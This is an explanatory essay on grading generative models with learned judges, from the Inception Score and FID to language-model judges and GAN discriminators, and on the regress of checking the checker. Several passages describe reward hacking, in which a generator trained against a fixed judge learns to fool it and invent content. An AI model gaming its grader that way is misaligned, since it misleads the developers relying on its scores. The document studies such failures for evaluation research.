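# Using one neural network to verify another's output, and the problem of verifying the verifier

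## How one neural network grades another's work, and who checks the grader

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from numerical settings, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts to fit data. Some networks only sort or label what they receive, while others, called generators, produce new material such as pictures, text, computer code or mathematical proofs. There is usually far too much of this output for people to read, so developers now give much of the work of assessing its quality to another neural network, called the judge. When the judge grades output only as right or wrong, as with a proof, researchers often call it a verifier.

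The correct grade for an output is called its ground truth. It may come from real data, a known answer or trusted people, and the more closely a judge's grades match it, the better the judge. But developers mostly want a judge for outputs whose ground truth nobody has, and its mistakes there can go unnoticed unless someone looks for them. One way to look is to train or instruct another model, called an adversary, to find outputs that the judge grades wrongly or flaws that it has missed.

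### Why generated output is hard to grade

A network that names the animal in a photograph is easy to grade by counting its right answers. Summaries are harder to grade because a news article has no single right summary. Older automatic scores such as BLEU (for translations) and ROUGE (for summaries) count the words and phrases that a machine's text shares with one written by a person. This can mislead, because two good summaries may have few words in common, while a summary that gets the verdict of a trial backwards can share nearly every word with a correct one. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, credit these scores with speed and consistency but find that they miss nuance and do poorly on stories and instructions.

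A careful human reader would catch the grader's wrong verdict, but careful readers are expensive and disagree with one another. MT-Bench, a benchmark for testing language models as judges, includes more than 5,000 human judgements on pairs of model answers, and the people agreed about 80% of the time, as Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) notes in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*.

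A statistical model that assigns probabilities to images can be graded by the probability it gives to real images it has never seen, which seems to avoid the need for human readers. But many generators only produce samples and assign no usable probabilities. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (Borji, 2018) puts generative adversarial networks (GANs) in this class. A GAN is an image generator that learns by competing with a second network, which learns to tell generated images from real ones. Researchers can try to estimate the missing probabilities from samples, but this takes a very large number of samples even for patches of six pixels by six.

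Even if the probability were available, it would not show whether a generator makes good pictures. Borji relays a counterexample from Theis and colleagues, in which a program draws from an excellent generator one time in a hundred and from a terrible one otherwise. The program gives any real image at least a hundredth of the probability that the excellent generator gives it. On the logarithmic scale that researchers use, this lowers the score by at most about 4.6 units, however large the image, while totals for large images can run to thousands. The program therefore scores almost as well as the excellent generator, even though 99 of every 100 pictures it makes are bad. Conversely, a program that reproduces its training images with slight noise makes superb pictures but gets a poor score.

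### Three kinds of learned judge

A learned judge needs only the samples. The earliest widely used one for generated images was Inception, a classifier trained to name the object in a picture using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The Inception Score is higher when the classifier labels each generated image confidently and the labels vary across the set. The Fréchet Inception Distance compares the classifier's internal features for generated and real images. Borji called the Inception Score perhaps the most widely adopted score for GANs. However, Inception was not trained to recognise a good picture, so a defect that doesn't affect how it labels the object may barely change the score.

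A reward model is trained specifically to grade. Developers show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better. They collect many of these choices and train the model to predict them. The model then gives each new answer a score, and developers adjust a generator's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A training run produces too many answers for people to grade, so the reward model grades them instead.

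A language-model judge often needs no special training. A developer writes an instruction for a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots. Gu and colleagues distinguish four forms of instruction: give a score, answer yes or no, pick the better of two, or choose from a list. To grade a summary of an article, the developer might ask for a rating from 1 to 5, or ask whether the article supports a given sentence. The model generates its verdict in the same way as any other text, so it can go wrong as other generators do. Small changes in the instruction's wording can change the verdict, and *Who judges the judges?* (2026) lists biases towards answers in a certain position, certain styles and the judge's own output.

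### Measuring a generator and training one

Developers use a judge's score either to measure a finished generator or to shape one. They measure a generator to report how good it is or to compare it with a rival. They shape it by training it to score higher, or by keeping only the outputs or versions that score best. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) call these uses "performance evaluation" and "model enhancement", and add a third, making or labelling data, which often feeds back into training. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) uses a separate term, "regulator", for a judge whose reports are acted on.

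A judge's errors can do more harm when developers use its approvals to train a generator or select its outputs than when they only use them to measure it. Suppose, as an invented example, that a judge approves any summary full of exact figures, whether or not the figures appear in the article. Suppose also that a finished generator invents figures in 2 of every 100 summaries. If the judge only measures the generator, this weakness throws the overall approval rate off by two points at most. But if developers train the generator on the judge's approvals, every invented figure earns a reward. Training can then make invented figures more common, and the approval rate may rise while the summaries get worse. Selection can have a similar effect without changing the generator's weights. If developers generate a hundred summaries and keep the one with the highest score, it may well be one that the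 judge got wrong.

A judge's accuracy depends on the outputs it grades. A developer might find that a judge is 95% accurate on a model's current outputs, but training the model against that judge changes the outputs, and the judge may be less accurate on the new ones.

### Who checks the judge?

If model A summarizes a long article and model B reads and approves the summary, how do we know B is right?

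A person could check B's approval of the summary by reading the article. That would settle whether B was right, but B would then have saved no work. They could instead test B on a few hundred other summaries that people have already graded and, if it does well, trust its approval here. This is reasonable to the extent that the new summary resembles the old ones. Or they could ask a third model, C, whether B judged well.

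*Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) surveys systems that include a model like C, called a "meta-judge". The meta-judge receives the original request, the answer and the judge's evaluation, and then accepts, corrects or discards the evaluation. In one system, several models scored a judge's verdicts and threw out the weak ones, which raised precision (the share of accepted verdicts that were correct) by more than 15% on JudgeBench, a test set for judges. But the researchers could measure this gain only because JudgeBench comes with the right answers. Without those answers, C's approval needs support just as B's did. A model D could check C, but then something would have to check D. Corrada-Emmanuel calls this regress "infinite monitoring chains".

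Corrada-Emmanuel adds, however, that the work gets simpler further up the chain. A has to write a page of prose, whereas a judge comparing two such pages has only three possible answers (the first, the second or a tie), which are much easier to count and cross-check. Adding C therefore doesn't settle who checks the grader, but it may make the checking easier.

*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) argues that when one language model judges another, the justification is circular by construction, and that neither a better model nor better calibration can fix this. This seems too strong. B's approval alone is weak evidence if B has the same blind spots as A, but B's record on summaries that people have graded is a different kind of evidence, which does not depend on B's own word. The same is true of evidence that B can look up. A more capable C that never sees the article may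 even be less useful than a weaker one that does. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* compares judges that see only the output with judges that also see the source material. On RAGTruth, a collection of machine answers with the unsupported statements marked, the most capable judge without the source scored 0.217 on F1, a measure of error-finding on which 1 is perfect, while a middling judge with the source scored 0.336. On another test set, LLM-AggreFact, the best judge without the source reached a balanced accuracy of 0.587, where random guessing gets 0.5, and the worst judge with the source reached 0.775.

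Sextus Empiricus, a Greek sceptic who probably lived in the second or third century, wrote that someone who has seen a picture of Socrates, but never Socrates, cannot tell whether the picture is a good likeness. The passage, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* (2014), is about the senses and the outside world, but a judge that isn't given the article is in much the same position.

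### Agrippa's trilemma

Sextus also preserved the general form of the regress, which he took from a set of five argumentative moves, or modes, that ancient tradition credits to an earlier sceptic named Agrippa. Two of the modes concern disagreement and the relativity of appearances. The other three make up what philosophers now call Agrippa's trilemma, or the epistemic regress problem.

If every claim needs a justification, and every justification needs another, the chain of reasons must go on forever, return to the original claim, or stop at something the speaker simply assumes. *Agrippan Pyrrhonism and the Challenge of Disagreement* points out that the three modes, one for each of these outcomes, need one another because each rules out a response that the others allow. In the case of the summary, C checks B, D checks C, and so on without end; or B and C check each other; or the developer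 stops at some point and decides to trust a particular judge or group of people.

Most people would stop checking at some point and trust a grader without testing it. Sextus Empiricus gives two replies to this kind of move in *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*. An opponent may assume the opposite with equal right, and if a bare assumption is good enough, one could assume the conclusion directly. The second reply applies to neural networks that grade other networks. A developer who is willing to trust grader B without any test could have trusted network A without any test, and not used B at all.

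Sextus concluded that we should suspend judgement. A developer who must decide today whether to release a summarising tool cannot do that, but does not need the proof Sextus asked for either. A judge that is wrong once in a thousand times may be adequate for news summaries, even though nobody can prove it right in any single case. The trilemma rules out a chain of judges that needs no stopping point. It leaves open whether some stopping points are better than others, for example because they are easier to test or harder to fool.

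Economists call this problem guarding the guardians. In his 2007 Nobel lecture, Leonid Hurwicz took up the Roman poet Juvenal's question of who guards the guardians and the "infinite regress of guardians" it suggests. He found several ways to end the regress: mechanical devices that need no guard (his example is a parking-lot exit that slashes tyres), guards who watch one another in a circle, officials of unusual integrity, and voters at the top. Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, designed a contract that makes the monitor answerable for monitoring. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, is more pessimistic. If every monitor is self-interested and may miss some wrongdoing, and if neighbours in the chain can strike private deals, honest monitoring requires rewards or punishments that grow without limit. Similar training may be enough to make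 neural networks fail together, even without such deals.

The problem of verifying the verifier resembles what Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, called the "experimenter's regress". In *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, Collins (2018) recalls that the idea arose from early, disputed claims to have detected gravitational waves, when the only reliable sign of a competent experiment was that it gave the right result, and physicists disagreed about what that result was. In *The experimenters' regress*, Godin and Gingras (2002) recognised this as the ancient debate about scepticism and proposed the answer of the "mitigated" sceptics, who accepted beliefs that were good enough to work with, though not certain.

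There are five views on where the checking of neural networks should stop. Some hold that a fixed judge is enough if it has been tested against human judgments. Others hold that a judge needs an adversary, that judges can check one another, that the last check should be a program that nobody trained, such as a proof checker, or that people must do the last check. The views differ on whether checking an output is easier than producing it, what happens when a generator is trained against its judge, how much human labelling a judge can save, and whether people can still judge the work.

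## First view: a fixed judge, tested against people, is enough

On the first view, a validation study is enough to verify the judge. Developers draw a sample of outputs, ask trusted people to grade them, and compare those grades with the judge's. If the grades agree well enough, developers use the judge in place of the people. The judge is fixed, meaning that its weights stay the same while developers use its scores, so the study's findings should remain true of it.

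The argument for this view is the usual argument for sampling. Suppose a developer has 10,000 summaries to grade, picks 400 at random for people to read, and finds that the judge agrees with them on 360. Using standard statistics, the developer can estimate that the judge would agree with people on between 87% and 93% of the whole collection. The developer can accept this estimate without trusting the judge or understanding how it works, and so doesn't need a second judge to check the first.

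For many kinds of output, the people a judge is tested against don't need to be verified themselves, because there is no further fact for them to get wrong. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) contrasts code, which either runs or doesn't, with the quality of a chatbot's reply, where human judgement defines the correct grade. Using a judge can also save a lot of time. *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026) cites a clinical study in which a language-model judge cut evaluation time by 96% compared with human experts. A judge slightly worse than a careful reader may still be the better choice if it can grade everything and the reader can grade only one item in fifty.

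### The Inception Score

*Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2016) proposed the Inception Score as an alternative to human graders. Inception takes an image and outputs 1,000 probabilities, one for each ImageNet class. For a sharp photograph of an airliner, nearly all the probability goes to "airliner". For a blurry image, it spreads over many classes. The score rewards both confident labels and variety among the images.

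Write p(y|x) for the list of probabilities that Inception gives to one image x, and p(y) for the average of these lists over all the generated images. The score compares the two using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one list of probabilities is from another. To compute it, take each class, multiply the image's probability for that class by the logarithm of the ratio between that probability and the average one, and add up the results. The divergence is zero if the lists are identical. The Inception Score averages it over all images (the E in the formula) and then undoes the logarithm:

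IS = exp( E[ KL( p(y|x) || p(y) ) ] )

An example with two classes and two images shows how this works. If Inception gives the first image (0.9, 0.1) and the second (0.1, 0.9), the average list is (0.5, 0.5). The divergence for the first image is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.368. The second image gives the same number by symmetry, and exp(0.368) is about 1.44. Other pairs of images give these scores:

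| First image | Second image | Average | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5) | about 1.44 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 2 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |

The Inception score is roughly the number of different classes that the Inception network can recognize in a set of images. Two blurry images get the minimum score, and so do two perfectly clear images of the same thing.

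*A Note on the Inception Score* (Barratt and Sharma, 2018) shows that the logarithm of the score is the mutual information between the image and its class label, which measures how much seeing the image reduces uncertainty about the label. In symbols, ln(IS) = H(y) − H(y|x), where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Seeing an image cannot increase the uncertainty on average, so the logarithm is at least 0 and the score at least 1. Uncertainty about which of 1,000 labels applies is at most ln(1000), so the score is at most 1,000.

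Salimans and colleagues compared the score with human graders by hiring workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The workers saw an even mixture of generated images and real ones from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and correctly told them apart 78.7% of the time. When the researchers kept only the top 1% of generated images by Inception Score, accuracy fell to 71.4%, so images with high scores were harder to tell from real ones. The score also ranked the image sets sensibly. Real images got 11.24, the best generator got 8.09, and a version without the component that keeps a generator from repeating itself got 3.87.

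This validation study was thin by later standards. An accuracy of 71.4% is still well above the 50% expected from guessing. The claim that the score tracks quality across generators rests partly on the researchers' impression of the pictures. The human judgments weren't stable either. The researchers could correctly identify more than 95% of the images, and the workers' results changed drastically after they got feedback on their mistakes.

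### The Fréchet Inception Distance

The formula for the Inception Score does not use real images. A program that stored one clear photograph of each of the thousand ImageNet classes and output them repeatedly would score close to the maximum. Barratt and Sharma give a simpler example in which the "images" are single numbers from two overlapping classes, one centred on −1 and the other on +1. A generator that reproduced these numbers faithfully would score lower than one that produced only very large negative and positive numbers, because the classifier is more certain of a number's class when the number is far from the overlap.

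Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) to bring the real images in. The calculation has four steps:

1. Run the real images through Inception, but stop at a late layer, before the class probabilities. At this point the network describes each image by 2,048 numbers, called its features.
2. Compute the mean of each feature over all the images, and the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and which features rise and fall together.
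3. Do the same for a large set of generated images. Heusel and colleagues used 50,000.
4. Treat each set of features as a Gaussian, the many-dimensional version of a bell curve, and compute the distance between the two Gaussians.

With m_r and C_r for the mean and covariance of the real images' features, and m_g and C_g for those of the generated images, the formula is:

FID = ||m_r − m_g||² + Tr( C_r + C_g − 2(C_r C_g)^(1/2) )

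The first term is the squared distance between the two means. The second, in which Tr stands for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, measures the difference in spread. With only one feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. For example, if real images had mean 3 and standard deviation 1, and generated ones had mean 5 and standard deviation 2, the distance would be 4 + 1 = 5. A distance of 0 means the two sets have the same mean and covariance. The researchers chose the Gaussian because it requires the fewest assumptions beyond the mean and covariance.

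The researchers tested FID by damaging photographs of celebrities' faces in six ways: noise, blur, black rectangles, a swirl effect, random black and white pixels, and mixing in ImageNet pictures of other things. FID rose steadily with the amount of damage, while the Inception Score fluctuated, stayed flat or even moved the wrong way. The test needed no panel of graders because the researchers had done the damage themselves and already knew how the images should rank. But the test is limited because some of this damage, such as the black rectangles, is unlike the errors generators usually make.

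FID displaced the Inception Score. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues, 2026) calls it arguably the most widely used measure for image generators, and *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (Lee and Kim, 2026) describes versions for video, audio and protein structures.

### Language models as judges

Both of these scores grade a whole set of images at once, but a language-model judge can grade a single answer and give reasons for the grade. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) established the method.

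The prompt contains the user's question, the answer or answers to grade, and instructions. The instructions often include a rubric, which lists the qualities to judge and the requirements for each grade. The study tested pairwise comparison, with ties allowed, and single-answer grading. Pairwise comparison picks up finer differences, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. With either method, the prompt can include a correct answer for the judge to consult.

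The order in which a judge sees two answers can change its verdict. Zheng and colleagues had the same model answer each question twice, producing pairs of very similar answers, and showed each pair to three judges in both orders. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, gave consistent verdicts in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Anthropic's Claude-v1 in 24%. The inconsistent verdicts mostly favoured whichever answer came first. The usual remedy is to ask twice, with the answers swapped, and to record a tie unless the same answer wins both times.

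GPT-4 also misjudged mathematics, accepting a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. Sometimes it could solve the same problem when asked separately, which suggests that checking an answer may not always be easier than producing one. When the researchers had it write its own solution first and then gave it that solution as a reference, the failures fell to 3 in 20.

To compare GPT-4's verdicts with people's, the researchers wrote 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories such as writing, coding and mathematics. Six models answered them, and 58 human graders, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes. Agreement means the chance that two randomly chosen graders give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. On the first question of each conversation, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, and people agreed with one another 81% of the time.

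Those figures, which are the ones researchers remember, leave out ties. GPT-4's verdicts that changed with the order of the answers counted as ties, so only 859 of the 1,343 votes remained. With all votes included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time and people agreed with one another 63% of the time, while random choice among three verdicts would give 33%. On the follow-up questions, people agreed with one another 67% of the time and GPT-4 agreed with them 66% of the time.

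A judge that reliably sides with the majority will agree with people more often than they agree with each other. Suppose that two of three graders prefer answer A and the third prefers B. Only one of the three pairs of graders agrees, but a judge that picks A agrees with two of the three graders. This higher agreement is a good reason to use such a judge, provided that the majority is right.

The 85% figure also depends on which models were compared. Agreement between GPT-4 and people rose from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. The six models ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, which had no training as an assistant and gave rambling, repetitive answers. For a developer comparing two versions of the same product, agreement is closer to 70%.

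The models and numbers in this study are long out of date, but researchers still use its form of argument, which is to measure how often people agree with one another and then show that the judge agrees with them about as often. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) follows it closely. The researchers could not label all their chatbot responses by hand, so an expert labelled 320 of them and a language model labelled the full set. On the main question, the model's agreement with the expert was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a second expert's agreement with the first was 0.54. The researchers concluded that the difficulty lay more in the distinctions they were asking for than in the judge.

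### How good is good enough?

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) offers a statistical test for deciding whether a judge can replace human graders, which an agreement rate doesn't settle. The judge and at least three people grade the same 50 to 100 items. The researcher then sets one person aside and checks, item by item, whether that person's grades or the judge's are closer to those of the remaining people. The judge beats the person if it does at least about as well, after an allowance for the higher cost of human grading. The allowance is larger for experts than for crowd workers. The researcher repeats this for each person, and the judge passes if it beats at least half of them. If it passes, Calderon and colleagues write, "researchers can confidently rely on the LLM's annotations for their work".

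Researchers use this procedure, which is the most explicit form of the first view. For *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), three graduate students labelled 50 items for each of two tasks. One Gemini model beat two of the three students on the first task, and another beat all three on the second. The researchers then used the two models in place of people. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) uses the same test.

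The test is strict enough that some judges fail it. Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten collections of human-graded data, and with a plain prompt none of them passed on MT-Bench, the set of questions that had established the method. Results also varied within a single task. On photographs of skin lesions, the models passed on questions about colour but did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders, so a developer who had tested the judge only on colour would have been wrong to trust it on shape.

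Omar and colleagues have since removed the requirement that the same people grade every item. Their test draws three human grades for each item, replaces one with the judge's, and checks whether the mixed panel agrees nearly as well as the all-human one. By default, disagreement may grow by at most a tenth. They ran the test on 18 judges, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, and on 20 collections of text, images, audio and video. Not every judge can take every kind of input, which left 201 pairings of judge and collection. The judges passed in 71 of these when they had to reason step by step before answering, and in 95 when the researchers took the best of up to five prompting methods for each judge. The second figure may be slightly too high, since trying several prompts on the same items gives each judge several chances to pass by luck.

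The task made the most difference. In the step-by-step setting, every judge passed the test on restaurant reviews, and none passed it on the collections about persuasion, loneliness and hate speech. Vague questions can't explain all of these failures, because people agreed almost perfectly on the loneliness collection, at 0.90, and replacing one person with the best judge lowered agreement to 0.61.

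These results are compatible with the first view. They show that a judge's record on one task is a poor guide to its record on another, but also that about 100 items were often enough to test it on the new task. The test also seems to measure the right thing. One of the 20 collections, based on CIFAR-10, has known correct labels, and people label it with 94% accuracy. Eight of the nine combinations of judge and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

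### Same pictures, different scores

Image scores have not routinely been tested this way, and their problems reflect that. Barratt and Sharma computed the Inception Score of 50,000 real CIFAR-10 images with three versions of the Inception network. The versions were almost equally accurate at classifying ImageNet images, the task Inception was built for (77.2%, 77.7% and 75.6%), but they gave the CIFAR-10 images scores of 9.7, 10.9 and 11.2. The first two scores differ by more than 11%, whereas the best generator in the 2016 study beat the runner-up by about 7%.

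One solution is for everyone to use the same copy of the network. Their scores can then be compared, which is an advantage of a fixed judge. Barratt and Sharma showed that scores from different papers may not be comparable, and that a small lead may reflect chance variation in the network's training. They scored only real photographs, so they did not show that changing the network would change which of two generators scores higher.

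Their second, more fundamental criticism is that Inception was trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, which match the ten classes of CIFAR-10 poorly. The ten labels it assigns most often to CIFAR-10 images include "threshing machine", "milk can" and "fox squirrel", none of which is a CIFAR-10 class. Its average uncertainty was 1.97 bits on ImageNet images, 4.66 on CIFAR-10 images and 6.51 on random noise, so its uncertainty on real CIFAR-10 photographs was closer to its uncertainty on noise than on ImageNet. Yet CIFAR-10 was the collection on which the score had passed its original comparison with people, and researchers went on to use the score for images of bedrooms, flowers and faces. Barratt and Sharma advised using a classifier trained on the same collection as the generator.

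FID doesn't use the class labels, but it still depends on the features that Inception learned in order to assign them. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) reports the kind of validation study that the first view calls for, on a larger scale than anyone had tried before. More than 1,000 paid participants gave 207,000 answers. They looked at single images, some real and some from one of 41 generators, and said whether each was real. A generator did well if people often mistook its images for real ones.

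Outside CIFAR-10, people's answers did not correlate strongly with any common score based on Inception. The scores were least reliable for diffusion models, a newer kind of generator that makes a picture by removing noise step by step. On three of the four image collections, diffusion models fooled people most often, yet GANs frequently had better FIDs. Maps of which parts of a picture affected the distance suggested a reason. In portraits, Inception's features responded mostly to things other than the face, and in bedrooms, to a single object.

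The researchers also tried replacing Inception with other networks. With DINOv2, which learned from a large and varied set of unlabeled images, the distance largely agreed with people's answers. They also checked whether the original mismatch arose because diffusion models make less varied pictures or because people mistake unusual real photographs for fakes, but neither explanation accounted for it.

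This is a good reply to the criticism, and it uses the first view's own method of comparing the judge with people and replacing it if it fails. But it changes what the view can claim, because a validation study stops applying once the outputs change enough, and nobody can tell from the judge's scores that this has happened. Inception's weights had not changed since researchers first compared its scores with human judgement, but the generators had, and the old result did not carry over to the new ones. The field can also be slow to act on a failed test, as FID's continued popularity in 2026 shows.

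### One number for two questions

Better features cannot fix every flaw in FID, because FID compares only means and covariances, whichever network supplies the features. Suppose a single feature is −1 for half of the real images and +1 for the other half. Among the generated images, it is 0 for three quarters and −2 or +2, equally often, for the rest. Both sets have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the distance between them is zero, although no generated image has the same value as any real one. Vashist and colleagues make the same point with two different pentagons of points.

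They also computed FID between sets of real ImageNet photographs and the full training collection of 1.2 million. A random set of 10,000 scored 4.13, a set of 30,000 scored 1.37 and a set of 50,000 scored 0.85. Researchers would normally take any of these scores as a sign of a very strong generator. A program could score 4.13 just by memorising 10,000 photographs, less than 1% of the collection.

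A single number also cannot show whether a generator makes unrealistic pictures or realistic pictures of too few things. Vashist and colleagues propose reporting two distances instead, one from generated images to the nearest real ones and one from real images to the nearest generated ones. The judge is still fixed, but its results are more useful.

Lee and Kim examined a case in which FID and a reward model called ImageReward disagree. When the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 takes more steps to remove noise, its pictures score better on ImageReward, but its FID, measured against a collection of everyday photographs called COCO, gets worse. Lee and Kim split the FID distance into separate directions and traced two thirds of the increase to one that roughly measures how simple the composition is. With more steps, the generator's pictures drift towards a single clean subject, while COCO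 is full of cluttered scenes. The increase in FID correctly reflected the growing difference between the two sets, but FID doesn't measure how good each picture looks.

A similar problem in video has an easier fix. The usual video version of FID takes its features from a network trained to recognise human actions, and its score barely changes when a clip flickers. Taking features from another video network, VideoMAE-v2, makes it more sensitive to flicker. In both cases, a defender of a fixed judge can say that the judge was unsuited to the question, and that comparing its results with people's judgments on that question would have shown this.

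### When people disagree

The test against people is also limited when people hardly agree with one another, because there is little for a judge to match. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a judge that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, so they recommend the test only where agreement is at least 0.2. Most of their collections in which people chose between generated outputs had agreement below 0.2, and for generated videos it was 0.04. Choosing the better of two outputs is one of the most common tasks developers use judges for, but in these collections a pass means only that the judge adds no more noise than another person would.

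The result also depends on who does the grading. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), which is about scoring students' written answers, cites one study in which an early ChatGPT did better than crowd workers but worse than trained annotators, and another in which a later version did better than both. A judge can pass easily because the human graders are careless. If the graders split into a larger and a smaller group with different views, a judge that follows the larger group will usually pass, even if it serves the smaller group badly. Omar and colleagues suggest testing each group separately when this difference matters.

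An error that the judge shares with its graders is harder to deal with. If both mistake a confident tone for accuracy, they will both approve answers that are confident but wrong, and each one will count as a success in the validation study. Omar and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation of any test that relies on human grades. More graders of the same kind would not help, but graders with more time or access to the source material might.

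When Salimans and colleagues introduced the Inception Score, they offered it as a "rough guide" only for generators trained by some other criterion. They warned that training a generator directly for a high score would produce images that merely fool the classifier.

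## Second view: a judge needs an adversary

On the second view, a judge that has passed a validation study still needs an adversary, because the study covers only the kinds of output that developers sampled. Suppose a judge is right about nearly all summaries but wrongly approves one bad kind, which makes up 1 in 10,000 of them. A random sample of 400 summaries has about a 4% chance of containing any of that kind. The error matters little while the bad kind is rare, but training a generator on the judge's approvals can make it common, as in the example of the invented figures.

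Grading more summaries at random is a slow way to find such an error. People would have to read about 30,000 summaries to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and further training would then change the outputs. An adversary may find the error much sooner, so that developers can correct the judge. It may also point out the flaw in a bad summary before the judge grades it.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post by Brown-Cohen and Kenton, describes experiments at Google DeepMind with reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which trains a generator on a judge model's scores. Reward hacking means getting high scores without doing the task well. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, "no matter how intelligent", will find and exploit its flaws unless developers add something to prevent it. In every setup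 they tried, a generator trained directly on a language model's scores learned to fool that model.

### Generative adversarial networks

The first working system of this kind was the GAN, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced for images. Its judge, called the discriminator, estimates the probability that an image is real. Unlike Inception, the discriminator keeps learning while the generator trains. The generator acts as its adversary, and every fake image that passes for real becomes a lesson for the discriminator. Training repeats two steps:

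1. Take a batch of real images and a batch of generated ones, and adjust the discriminator's weights so that it gives the real ones higher probabilities and the generated ones lower probabilities.
2. Generate a new batch, and adjust the generator's weights so that the discriminator gives these images higher probabilities.

Write D(x) for the probability that the discriminator gives to image x. Both networks then play for a single quantity, V, which the discriminator tries to make as large as possible and the generator as small as possible:

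min over G, max over D: V(D, G) = E_real[ log D(x) ] + E_gen[ log(1 − D(x)) ]

The first term averages over real images and the second over generated ones. Early in training, the discriminator can reject generated images so confidently that the second term gives the generator almost no gradient, so Goodfellow and colleagues suggested training the generator to maximise log D(x) on generated images instead.

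For any given generator, the best possible discriminator has a simple formula. Let p_real(x) be the density of real images at x, which is roughly how often such an image turns up in the real collection, and let p_gen(x) be the same for the generator. Then:

D*(x) = p_real(x) / ( p_real(x) + p_gen(x) )

If an image has density 0.3 among real images and 0.1 among generated ones, the discriminator's best output is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. In an even mixture of real and generated images, three out of four images like this one would be real. The generator can improve by producing more such images and fewer of those it overproduces. The game reaches equilibrium only when the two densities are equal everywhere. The best discriminator then outputs 0.5 for every image, which is equivalent to guessing, and V equals −log 4, or about −1.39.

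Goodfellow and colleagues proved this for networks with unlimited capacity, and also proved that training reaches this result if the discriminator is as good as possible at every step. Real networks have limited capacity, and developers stop each discriminator update early to save computing time. If the generator trains for too long without an update to the discriminator, it can collapse onto a few images that pass, a failure the researchers called "the Helvetica scenario". A fixed judge is the extreme case because it is never updated.

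The training program in this game always knows whether the discriminator was right, because it took each image either from the real collection or from the generator, so nobody has to grade the images. The regress can end at a dataset because the discriminator only has to decide whether an image belongs with the real ones. No dataset serves the same purpose for an open-ended question, such as whether a proposed experiment is sound. Developers who had a complete collection of sound experiments to compare it with would have little need for a judge.

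### Fresh critics and tournaments

The discriminator left over from training is poorly suited to evaluating the finished generator, because the generator was trained to produce images that this discriminator classifies as real. One remedy is to freeze the generator, train a new discriminator from scratch on its images, and test the new discriminator on real and generated images it has not seen. Scores of this kind are called neural network divergences, because they measure how far apart two sets of images are by how well a neural network can learn to separate them.

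Goodfellow and colleagues showed that the best possible discriminator in a GAN raises V above −log 4 by twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard distance that is zero only if the two distributions are identical. An actual critic can do no better, so apart from sampling error, its score gives a lower bound on the true distance. If the critic can separate the images, they differ, but if it can't, they may still differ in a way it was too weak to learn.

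A newly trained critic is more likely than FID to detect memorisation. A program that stores 10,000 real photographs keeps producing the same ones, so a large enough critic can learn to tell them from new real photographs. But each evaluation requires training a network, and the scores are comparable only if everyone trains the same kind of critic in the same way.

In *Skill Rating for Generative Models*, Olsson, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018) used many existing discriminators instead of training a new one. They ran tournaments between saved copies of generators and discriminators. In each match, a discriminator judged a batch of generated images and a batch of real ones. The generator scored a win for every image, real or generated, that the discriminator got wrong, so a discriminator could not do well by calling everything fake. They turned the results into skill ratings with a system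 designed for chess players, in which beating a strong opponent counts for more.

A version of the Inception Score rated one generator of house-number photographs above the real photographs, at 8.86 against 8.09. The tournament ranked the real photographs first, at 1532 against 1530, and the weakest generator got 1487. Tournaments also worked on hand-drawn apples, for which no suitable pretrained network was available. A Fréchet distance based on house-number features stopped improving after 1,300 training steps, although the drawings kept looking better and their skill rating kept rising.

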